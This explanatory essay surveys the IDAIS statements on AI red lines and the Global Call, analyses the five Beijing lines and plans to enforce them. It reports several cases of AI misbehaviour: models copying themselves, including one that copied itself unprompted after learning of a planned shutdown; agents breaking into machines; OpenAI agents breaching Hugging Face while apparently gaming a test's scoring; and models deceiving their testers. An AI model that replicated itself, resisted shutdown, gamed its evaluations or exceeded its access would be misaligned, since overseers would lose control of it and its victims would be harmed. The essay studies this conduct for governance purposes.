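# Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists on AI red lines, 2023 to 2026, and the comparison with Pugwash

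## How the statements came about

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of closed meetings at which computer scientists and governance specialists from China and the West discuss the gravest dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The next four were in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In the first four statements, the signatories ask for "red lines", limits on AI that should hold whatever the benefit of crossing them. In September 2025 a much wider group, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and AI scientists, took the same demand to the United Nations in an open appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Several regular participants in the dialogues signed it.

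The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, brought scientists from East and West together during the Cold War to look for ways to reduce the nuclear danger. The comparison with them comes partly from the AI scientists, who invoked Cold War scientific cooperation in their Beijing statement. It also comes partly from sympathetic observers such as Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

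| Text | Date | Place | Hosts or organisers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | The case for joint action on AI risk |
| IDAIS-Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| IDAIS-Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
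| IDAIS-Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive their makers |
| Global Call | 22 September 2025 | United Nations, New York | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, Center for Human-Compatible AI | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
| IDAIS-London | 17–19 April 2026 (text published in May) | Royal Society, London | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI |

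The International Dialogues on AI Safety continued after Shanghai with a fifth meeting, in London. A version of the series' own site lists only the first four meetings, so it is easy to assume that the series ended in Shanghai. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all five. The university's Institute for AI Industry Research had already posted the full London text on 27 May, in a Chinese notice whose title begins with *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang* (2026).

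Some accounts also make smaller errors about dates and places. The series' site dates the first meeting to 31 October, the day the organisers released the statement, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote that day, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), that the scientists had met "earlier this month". Gardels places that meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit shortly afterwards. FAR.AI dates the Venice meeting to 6 to 8 September, while the series' site gives 5 to 8 September.

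### Who runs the dialogues and who pays

Four scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, was also at Tsinghua, as founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. All four signed again in London two and a half years later.

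A small staff does the day-to-day work. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk developed the first meeting with FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted every dialogue since. For its first years the forum was a "fiscally sponsored project" of FAR.AI, meaning that it had no separate legal existence and FAR.AI held its money. FAR.AI announced the end of that arrangement on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the separation to the second half of 2024, probably because the handover took several months. The two remain close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity.

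The organisers state that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Philanthropists fund it instead. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and another $150,000 in 2026. A larger sum seems to have come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that has long treated advanced AI as a serious risk. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* lists two grants from it, totalling $1,167,513, for the forum's work on AI policy in general, though this figure is second-hand because the wiki compiles other people's records. A Chinese sceptic could fairly point out that both funders are American, but the Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the second meeting and two Shanghai research institutes co-hosted the fourth.

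### How a meeting runs

The Beijing meeting of March 2024 shows the pattern most clearly. FAR.AI described it a week later in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the first day, the participants met among themselves at a hotel by the Summer Palace. They presented their AI safety research, discussed what regulation might look like, and agreed on a text proposing a list of red lines. On the second day, they showed the text to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

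The Venice meeting followed the same order but lasted three days. The opening sessions covered early-warning thresholds (measured levels of capability, short of a red line, that would trigger stricter testing or a halt), government AI safety institutes, and ways to check whether developers and states keep their commitments. The scientists based their statement on those discussions. The policy experts, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, arrived only after it was written, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In Shanghai, the scientists also finished their technical talks before they met senior officials and technology executives. Tsinghua's account of the London meeting covers three days of drafting and signing and mentions no session with officials.

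Because the scientists settle the text before any official joins them, the statement is theirs, and officials who read it the next day have conceded nothing. But outsiders learn very little about the second half of the meeting, when the officials take part. FAR.AI reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" in Beijing, but it named none of them and cited no other source. It did name one of the businessmen, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI.

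Signing a statement does not prove that someone attended the meeting in person. The series' site lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing and Nobel laureate, as a signatory of the 2024 Beijing statement. Yet Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote in *Special Edition*, its newsletter on Shanghai's World AI Conference of July 2025, that his trip there appeared to be his first to China. If that is right, he either joined the Beijing meeting remotely or signed the statement without taking part.

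The organisers also timed their work around larger events. The Oxford text came out on the eve of the British summit. The Shanghai dialogue ended the day before China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the World AI Conference. According to Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, Hinton and Yao met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, around the same time. Chen is one of the two dozen members of the Politburo, near the top of the Chinese state, and few arms-control academics could expect such a meeting. But it took place outside the dialogue, and the official summaries do not identify the risks the men discussed.

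Unlike the dialogues, which aim at a small number of officials, the Global Call aims at publicity. Its organisers gathered more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations before the launch. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at a high-level UN meeting (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025).

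### Misuse and loss of control

Two dangers, misuse and loss of control, recur in all these texts. In misuse, someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

Misuse is the more familiar of the two. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists deepfakes, biological or chemical risks and cyberattacks as examples in its summary of this year's International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs. The dialogues deal with the extreme end of that range. In 2023 the Oxford signatories warned that users could easily bypass developers' safety filters and that AI systems might soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction.

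By London, the concern had become much more specific. The signatories argued that AI both enables more people to do serious harm and increases the worst harm any of them can do. An attack on a hospital network or a power grid once took specialists weeks and required the resources of a well-funded group. Some frontier systems (the most capable ones at a given time) can now carry out such attacks for anyone with access. The signatories expected that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. They saw the same change happening more slowly in biology, where, they wrote, AI systems now outperform PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. The one-year forecast runs to the spring of 2027, so it is too early to judge.

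The Oxford signatories called loss of control "a serious risk" of future systems but did not elaborate. In Shanghai, the scientists made it their main subject and wrote that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. Deception is central to this argument because developers test a model before release and infer from its behaviour how it will behave afterwards. If the model can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, the inference fails without anyone noticing.

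The two dangers call for different remedies. Controlling who can use a system helps against misuse, so the London signatories recommended identity checks and early access for people who defend networks. Identity checks do not help when the system itself is the danger, and in that case the developer has to show that it is safe no matter who uses it.

Misuse and loss of control can be hard to tell apart in practice. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, from September 2026, describes how about 700 AI agents from the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, that July. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The damage looked like misuse, but the agents had acted autonomously. The London signatories had drawn a similar connection three months earlier,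 when they called the trouble in cybersecurity a warning about losing control of increasingly autonomous systems.

### Talks outside government

Diplomats sort international dialogues into tracks. In Track 1, governments talk to each other officially. In Track 1.5, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) defines it, government representatives and outside experts meet less formally. NTI's example is a dialogue between China and the United States on nuclear strategy, which two American research organisations ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. Track 2 excludes serving officials. *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, cites former US defence secretary William Perry's definition of Track 2 as a dialogue between non-officials that fills the gap in the official one.

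IDAIS is mostly Track 2. The drafting sessions fit that description, though not perfectly, since a senior executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the Venice statement. The briefings that follow look more like Track 1.5. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the researcher R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a separate Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security.

The gap Perry described has been wide in the case of AI. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The talks had not begun by mid-September, according to *Why Do America and China Differ over the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Olcott, Leahy and colleagues in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan. Meanwhile, Chinese think tanks and technology companies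 had been talking informally with American counterparts. Participants told the reporters that both sides feared losing control of very powerful systems, and that the technological race made it harder to agree on a response. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the official dialogue had been established and that its next meeting might follow in two months.

Disputes over chips and distillation have done the most to crowd out official talks on AI safety. Developers train AI models on specialised chips, and influential Americans want to keep the most advanced ones out of Chinese hands. Distillation is the practice of training a model on the output of a rival's. The Straits Times reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on a large scale, probably with their government's knowledge. Beijing called the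 charge "groundless". In that climate, officials discussing safety have to wonder what the other side will demand in return. Professors have less reason to worry about this because they have no chips to trade or export rules to defend.

This explains why the unofficial channels have stayed useful, but the founders did not give it as their reason for starting IDAIS. In October 2023 they stated more modest aims than acting as a go-between: a shared understanding of the risks, some influence on talks between governments, and a basis for later cooperation. They intended to inform the official talks, but they have also filled in for them.

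Gardels argues that commercial and military pressure has put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside can correct this. The founders do know it from the inside, but "disinterested" is a less accurate description of the whole group, because the Venice signatories included people from the AI developers Anthropic and Zhipu AI.

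The rivalry between the United States and China also affects work outside government. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and for measures to preserve America's lead over China. Xiao Qian is a deputy head of the Tsinghua institute for AI governance, whose director, Xue Lan, has signed three of the IDAIS statements. Her department had taken part in informal talks in the preceding weeks. She told Olcott and colleagues that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States, but that the essay had left them worried and disappointed, with less room for cooperation than they had expected.

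## What counts as a red line

The signatories use the term "red lines" for limits on what an AI system may do or be able to do, or on how people may use it. These limits differ from ordinary safety rules because no benefit is supposed to justify crossing them. A drug regulator, by contrast, may approve a dangerous drug for a deadly disease because its benefits outweigh its side effects. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable in kind, so states should prohibit them rather than manage them.

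Definitions of a red line differ in strictness. In *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and gave them a looser definition, a limit whose crossing should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Under that definition, a red line could call for a response without prohibiting anything.

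### Thresholds, moratoriums, bans and taboos

An early-warning threshold alerts developers and governments that a system is getting close to a red line. Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, distinguished the two at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. He asked governments to agree on red lines, test continuously for signs that a system anywhere was approaching one, and prepare responses, such as compulsory human oversight until the developer proves the system safe. In this scheme, a model that can complete most of the steps needed to copy itself sets off a warning but has not yet crossed the red line.

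Company safety policies tend to blur the difference between red lines and conditional stops. OpenAI's policy, as the Global Call's organisers quote it, requires a halt to the development of any model with "critical" cyber-offence capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The organisers cite this as a red line already in operation, but it doesn't meet their own definition because the halt ends once the safeguards exist. At the Seoul summit, AI companies similarly promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Such conditional stops may be sensible policy, but they permit a dangerous capability as soon as someone judges the safeguards adequate.

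A moratorium suspends an activity for a time or until a condition is met, and it stops harmless cases along with harmful ones. A moratorium on training very large models, for example, would delay a model for drug discovery as well as one for writing malicious software. The Global Call's organisers present red lines as a way to prevent severe harm while safe innovation continues.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go further and ban a whole class of systems. Its parties would agree not to build, or try to build, AI far more capable than any human. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce such a system, they would also give up activities that materially advance towards it. The Beijing signatories' narrower list would let a developer build a system of any size or general skill, provided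 it lacks a few specified abilities and does not do a few specified things. The difference is still one of degree, because prohibiting an ability bans the class of systems that have it.

A taboo needs no written rule, because people refrain from an act that has become shameful or unthinkable. Many scholars believe this has happened with the use of nuclear weapons. A red line is easier to defend where it matches an existing taboo. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and eight co-authors therefore want a red line to forbid something obviously unacceptable. They also want it to be clear enough to measure, and to apply everywhere.

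### Abilities, actions and uses

A red line can forbid an ability, an action or a use. "AI systems must not be able to break into a power grid" forbids an ability. "AI systems must not break into a power grid" forbids an action. "Nobody may use an AI system to break into a power grid" forbids a use.

Testers can look for an ability before release, so a regulator can enforce an ability line before anyone is harmed. But such a line also rules out systems that would never misuse the ability, and many dangerous abilities are useful. A system that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender. An action line allows harmless systems, but by the time anyone notices a breach, the action has already happened. Use lines, like ordinary criminal law, impose penalties after the event, and they do nothing about a system that acts on its own.

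Russell and his co-authors sort red lines into two groups, uses and behaviours. Rules on use limit what people may do with AI, as the European Union's restrictions on AI video surveillance do. A rule on behaviour would stop an AI agent from spying through a webcam, even if the spying would help with a legitimate request. Russell and his co-authors expect governments to enforce rules on use mainly by punishing violations, and rules on behaviour partly through design requirements.

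Even careful authors confuse red lines on what an AI system can do with red lines on what it does. The Global Call's organisers explain "behaviors" as "what the AI systems can do", which describes abilities. In their introduction, Field and colleagues quote the Beijing list as saying that no AI system should "copy or improve itself" without approval, but the signatories wrote that no system should "be able to" do so. Omitting those words turns a limit on ability into a limit on action, which a developer could meet with a system that is able to do these things but never has.

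*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes an international debate largely about capabilities, where developers would have to show before release that a model lacks a given dangerous capability. Middle powers' existing rules fit this approach poorly, so an agreement that defined red lines by capability would have little national practice to draw on.

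### The five Beijing lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, and the Beijing signatories said they would add more at later meetings.

| Line | What the system must not do or be able to do | Type | Terms without a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | Ability | "assistance", "similar" |
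| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence | Action | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Effect | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks autonomously | Ability | "serious", "equivalent" |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | Ability | "consistently" |

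The replication line says that no AI system should be able to copy itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Requiring approval can restrict what a system does but not what it is able to do, since a program that can copy itself with its owner's consent can usually do so without it. The limit on ability therefore depends mainly on "assistance", because a system that cannot make the copy without a person's help lacks the forbidden ability. The signatories extended the line to the creation of new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it also covers any system that could design its own successor.

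The power-seeking red line forbids AI systems from taking actions to "unduly" increase their power or influence. Some increase has to be acceptable, because giving an AI agent a password or a budget already increases its influence. The limit therefore depends on the word "unduly", and the signatories offered no way to measure it. The rule also seems to cover only actions taken for the purpose of increasing power, so it is unclear whether it applies to an agent that gains access to a server while doing another task.

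An AI system crosses the weapons red line if it "substantially" increases the ability of people, such as a terrorist group, to design weapons. Any chemistry textbook increases that ability a little, and advice that is useless to a trained chemist might greatly help a novice. Russell and his co-authors concede that this makes a ban on weapons advice hard to define. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which reports on a London session of 76 experts in December 2025, suggests measuring uplift in the case of manipulation by comparing how well people do alone with how well they do with an AI system's help. The same method would work for weapons, but someone would still have to decide how big a difference is too big. The clause also forbids violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Those conventions bind states rather than AI systems,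 so the signatories presumably meant that a system should not help anyone violate them.

Under the cyber red line, no AI system should be able to "autonomously" carry out attacks that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The signatories did not specify how large a loss counts as serious. Testers cannot reasonably cause such losses to check whether a system is capable of it, so they have to infer this from simulated attacks. Because of the word "autonomously", the line does not cover a system that makes a human hacker much more effective but cannot complete an attack alone.

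Deception comes last because it refers back to the other four red lines. A system crosses this line if it can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross one of the others. A chatbot that flatters its users or invents a source does not cross it. The clause protects the tests on which the rest of the list depends. It may also be the hardest of the five to check, because a system that can consistently deceive its testers can presumably pass a test for deception.

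All five sentences are about what an AI system does or can do, and none directly forbids a human act. But the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes the list as a call to prohibit developing systems that can do these things. That description turns the lines on power seeking and weapons assistance into limits on what a system can do as well, and it puts the duty on developers.

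### The Oxford shutdown clause

Five months earlier, in the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published, the Oxford signatories had recommended red lines whose crossing would require the "immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies. They wanted governments to cooperate in building and preserving the means to do this, but did not say where the lines should lie. The Beijing signatories specified the lines but left out the shutdown clause, relying on registration and testing to prevent breaches.

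The English and Chinese versions of the Oxford text differ slightly on prevention. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines. In Chinese, they must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval, which sounds more like a licensing requirement.

The Oxford clause is hard to combine with the Beijing list. Shutdown works when a red line forbids an action, because operators can turn off a system that attacks something. But when the line forbids an ability, researchers may not discover that ability until months after release. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which anyone needs to run it), people around the world will by then have copies that no government can recall. The Oxford signatories saw part of this problem and asked for open-source copies to be registered too.

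### The Fudan claim

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems had already crossed the replication line (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The team connected each of two models with published weights, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that let it run commands on a computer. They told each system to replicate itself on the local device and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if it produced a separate, running copy with the same functions as the original. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten, and neither model refused in any trial.

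A few months later, the same team extended the test to 32 systems. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported that 11 of them could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had rated their own models as a minimal risk, but they had mostly tested separate skills that copying requires rather than the whole task.

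Critics accepted the results but doubted their importance. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the task "rather trivial" because it took around thirty steps of a kind that language models already perform well. The post accepts as plausible that the systems had crossed the red line, but adds that they fell short of the stricter threshold set by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Computer viruses have also copied themselves for decades without people losing control of their computers.

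*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". It found only two studies on replication, the second Fudan paper and one other, and their findings conflicted. The rating measures the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and covers only models available up to mid-2025.

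Stronger evidence came in May 2026, when Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that AI agents had broken into vulnerable computers, installed a working model on them, and in some runs moved on from there to another machine. One Alibaba model copied itself in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts and another in 33 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, but it was copying Alibaba's model, not itself. Scientists quoted in Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) said autonomous self-replication was "no longer hypothetical". The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about a system escaping control than about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques.

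The wording of the Beijing statement better supports the Fudan team's position. The signatories required both human approval and assistance for copying, so a system that can copy itself with approval alone has crossed the line. The researchers approved the copying by asking for it, but gave no help once a trial had begun. One could object that supplying the hardware and tools was a kind of assistance.

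The more serious weakness is that the experiments left out what the signatories feared, which was systems that copy themselves against people's wishes and survive attempts to remove them. The second Fudan paper comes closest. In some runs, a system working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself unprompted. But the researchers had built that scenario, and the copying took place in a test environment.

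In the Palisade results, Alibaba's model crosses the line when it copies itself. Claude Opus 4.6 arguably does not, although it was far more successful at breaking into systems, because it installed neither a copy of itself nor a system "of similar or greater abilities". The maker of a closed model can therefore claim to respect the line merely because the model cannot access its own weights. The signatories did not specify whether "able" refers to skill or opportunity.

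If Alibaba's and Meta's models did cross the line, the Oxford clause would require someone to shut down every copy, which nobody has seriously proposed. Pan and colleagues say that millions of developers use these models.

### Cases from inside the laboratories

The replication line also covers self-improvement, which is hard to judge when it happens gradually. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Some of that code presumably helps to build the next Claude. People directed the work and approved the results, so the exception for "explicit human approval and assistance" appears to apply.

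It may not apply for long, and there may be no clear point at which it stops. Participants in the London session that The Future Society described observed that AI-driven self-improvement has already begun, which makes any particular limit look arbitrary. An engineer who signs off on hundreds of AI-written changes a day has explicitly approved them but may not understand them. A red line based on ability also depends on whether the system could do the work without the engineers, not on the share of code it writes. A company that keeps its engineers won't know whether the system could do so unless it tests for this.

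The cyber line has had a more direct test. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its own scale. OpenAI thereby came close to conceding that the model has the ability the Beijing signatories wanted no system to have. Two days later, it began to release the model in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The company can argue that this satisfies a rule requiring certain safeguards for certain abilities, but the Beijing line makes no exception for safeguards, and a refusal limits who can use an ability without removing it. Defending OpenAI under the Beijing text therefore requires arguing that "critical" on OpenAI's scale falls short of autonomous attacks that cause serious losses.

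The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved an action as well as an ability. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack another company. The cyber red line seems intended for exactly this kind of incident, but it requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A break-in that the victim detects and contains may cause neither, so the developer could argue that the line was not crossed.

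Power seeking is even harder to establish. METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour (August 2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. On that account, they gained access to systems that were not theirs in order to get a good score. They crossed the line if "unduly" refers to the result, but probably did not if the purpose matters. Under the Oxford clause, governments would have had to settle this question and then shut down every copy of the model behind the agents, including any that had no part in the attack.

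### Why start with prohibitions

The main argument for red lines is that rivals can agree on what to forbid before they agree on what they want. It has five premises:

1. China, the United States and other powers disagree about what AI is for, and will go on disagreeing.
2. Some outcomes would be disasters for all of them, whoever caused them.
3. Negotiators can describe these outcomes, and what leads to them, without settling what AI is for.
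4. A prohibition costs each power little, because none of them wants the outcome.
5. Each power can find out well enough whether the others comply.

If all five hold, governments should begin with a short list of prohibitions and leave the larger disagreements for later. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They point out that states negotiated the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the biological weapons convention during the Cold War, and that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The Beijing meeting offers some support. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, described "remarkable agreement" about AI safety and red lines. But he was describing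 scientists who had accepted an invitation to discuss extreme risks, and their agreement is weak evidence of their governments' positions.

The claim about shared disasters depends on both governments believing that the disasters could happen. Both can see that an engineered pandemic would not stop at a border. Loss of control over AI is less familiar, and a government that regards it as science fiction has no reason to give anything up to prevent it. A professor from China told Field and colleagues in an interview that people there did not think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, was possible. That is one person's impression, and Chinese scientists signed the Beijing statement, but it shows that a shared belief in the risk can't be assumed without evidence.

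The weakest claim is that accepting a red line means giving up little. It holds for nuclear launch, since neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It is much less convincing for cyberattacks, because states want offensive cyber capabilities and some have spent heavily on them. For self-improvement it may be false, since leading laboratories are openly trying to automate their own research. Participants in the London session expected governments and companies to cite national security and the race with China to justify exemptions. The argument is therefore strongest when nobody wants what is prohibited, which is not true of several of the Beijing lines.

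### Do vague lines bind anyone?

If a red line depends on the word "unduly" or "substantially", each party can decide for itself whether it has complied, and rivals in a dispute will each interpret the word in their own favour. Many participants in the London session warned that red lines could become "purely symbolic" without technical ways to check compliance.

The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed explained why it is difficult to make red lines more precise by adding numbers. The more exactly a threshold is defined, for instance as a score on a particular test, the less well it captures the danger, because a developer can stay under the score and still build the dangerous system. Older treaties had an easier task. The protocol on blinding lasers, which the draft treaty on superintelligence quotes, forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent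 blindness. That definition works because such a weapon has a recognisable function, whereas a general-purpose AI model has no single function that a treaty could name.

Defenders of red lines can answer that a general prohibition states what nobody may do, while technical bodies work out precise tests and revise them as the technology changes. The Beijing signatories asked for methods to "operationalize" their lines before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) does part of this work. It presents a benchmark that grades a model's ability to copy itself by levels, with a separate scale for how well the copying persists across different computing environments. With such a scale, negotiators could argue about which level to forbid instead of what "copy itself" means.

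This answer justifies drawing red lines, but not the current wording of the Beijing text, because nobody could enforce "unduly increase its power" today. The five sentences are better understood as instructions to whoever drafts the actual rules. Two and a half years later, most of those rules have still not been drafted.

### Are the ability lines already behind us?

A second worry is that governments and companies that see a red line crossed without consequence will take the next one less seriously. If the Fudan team is right, AI systems crossed the replication line within nine months of its publication. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the team's own project page, reports that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later helped to lead the Global Call, also thinks that even small models have crossed it. The cyber line may also have been crossed in September 2026. No catastrophe followed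 in either case, which is awkward for anyone who called the lines absolute.

One researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that developers might reach almost any near-term capability threshold and find it "not that big of a deal", after giving up real progress to avoid crossing it. Another said that a line drawn too early handicaps useful work and one drawn too late is useless. A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five of the 25 interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting of how far a company has automated its research, because it adapts as the facts change. But somebody still has to decide what to do about a worrying report.

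One possible reply is to forbid the action rather than the ability. The replication line would then cover systems that copy themselves without authorisation, which is how Russell and his co-authors phrase it. The Fudan systems, which were instructed to copy themselves, would mostly be permitted, while unauthorised copying would remain forbidden. This has a serious drawback for irreversible harms, since a rule that takes effect only once copies are spreading may be too late. Another reply is to keep the line on ability but set it at a more demanding level, such as copying that survives a determined effort to remove it. That is closer to what the signatories feared, but people may suspect that whoever reaches the new level will ask to move it again. The only protection is to agree on the level, and on what follows from crossing it, before any system reaches it.

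## How the lines would be enforced

Agreeing on a red line is of little use unless someone can tell when a system is approaching it and has the power to stop the developer. The five IDAIS statements contain different plans for this. In Oxford and Beijing, the signatories relied mainly on registration and audits. In Venice, they worked out a longer process in which more capable systems must pass stricter checks. In London, they left out most of that process and concentrated on keeping powerful systems away from criminals and terrorists.

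| Statement | What developers would do | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Register powerful models, accept outside audits, spend a third of AI research money on safety | Watch large data centres, track incidents, keep the means to shut systems down |
| Beijing, 2024 | Register models and training runs, show that they will not cross a red line | Adopt common rules, accept an international audit of them, tie market access to the result |
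| Venice, 2024 | Submit a safety case above a set threshold, monitor systems after release | Set up an international body, plan for emergencies, pay for verification research |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Test and monitor systems, design them to be safe from the start | Agree on "global verifiable red lines" and a body to coordinate them |
| London, 2026 | Delay risky releases, check users' identities | Build their own testing capacity, protect infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA |

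### Registration, audits and the burden of proof

The Oxford signatories wanted compulsory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above some level of capability, according to the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published. But developers do not know what a model can do until they have trained it. The Beijing signatories partly solved this by adding training runs to the register and letting the threshold depend on computing power as well as capability. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before they start training, so a government could learn of a dangerous project before the model exists. IDAIS gave no figure for either threshold. The Beijing signatories also wanted registration to give governments "levers" to stop a dangerous model's distribution and operation, which makes the register closer to a licence.

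Both groups put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a system will not cross a red line. Stuart Russell said at the time of the Oxford meeting that developers who can't do this "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The Beijing signatories named three kinds of evidence that might convince a regulator: rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. They joined these with "or", so a developer could offer only tests, which are the easiest of the three to produce and the least conclusive.

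The Oxford signatories also wanted developers to give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. If those predictions are wrong, the developer and its regulator both learn that the developer does not understand its own system, which is useful to know even if the system has done nothing dangerous.

At the Oxford meeting, the signatories wanted independent auditors to examine each developer's models and its information security, because a thief who copies a model's weights can ignore every rule that binds the developer. At the later Beijing meeting, they instead wanted an international audit of each country's regulations, with access to global markets depending on the result. Even a careful company could therefore lose customers abroad if its own government's rules were too weak.

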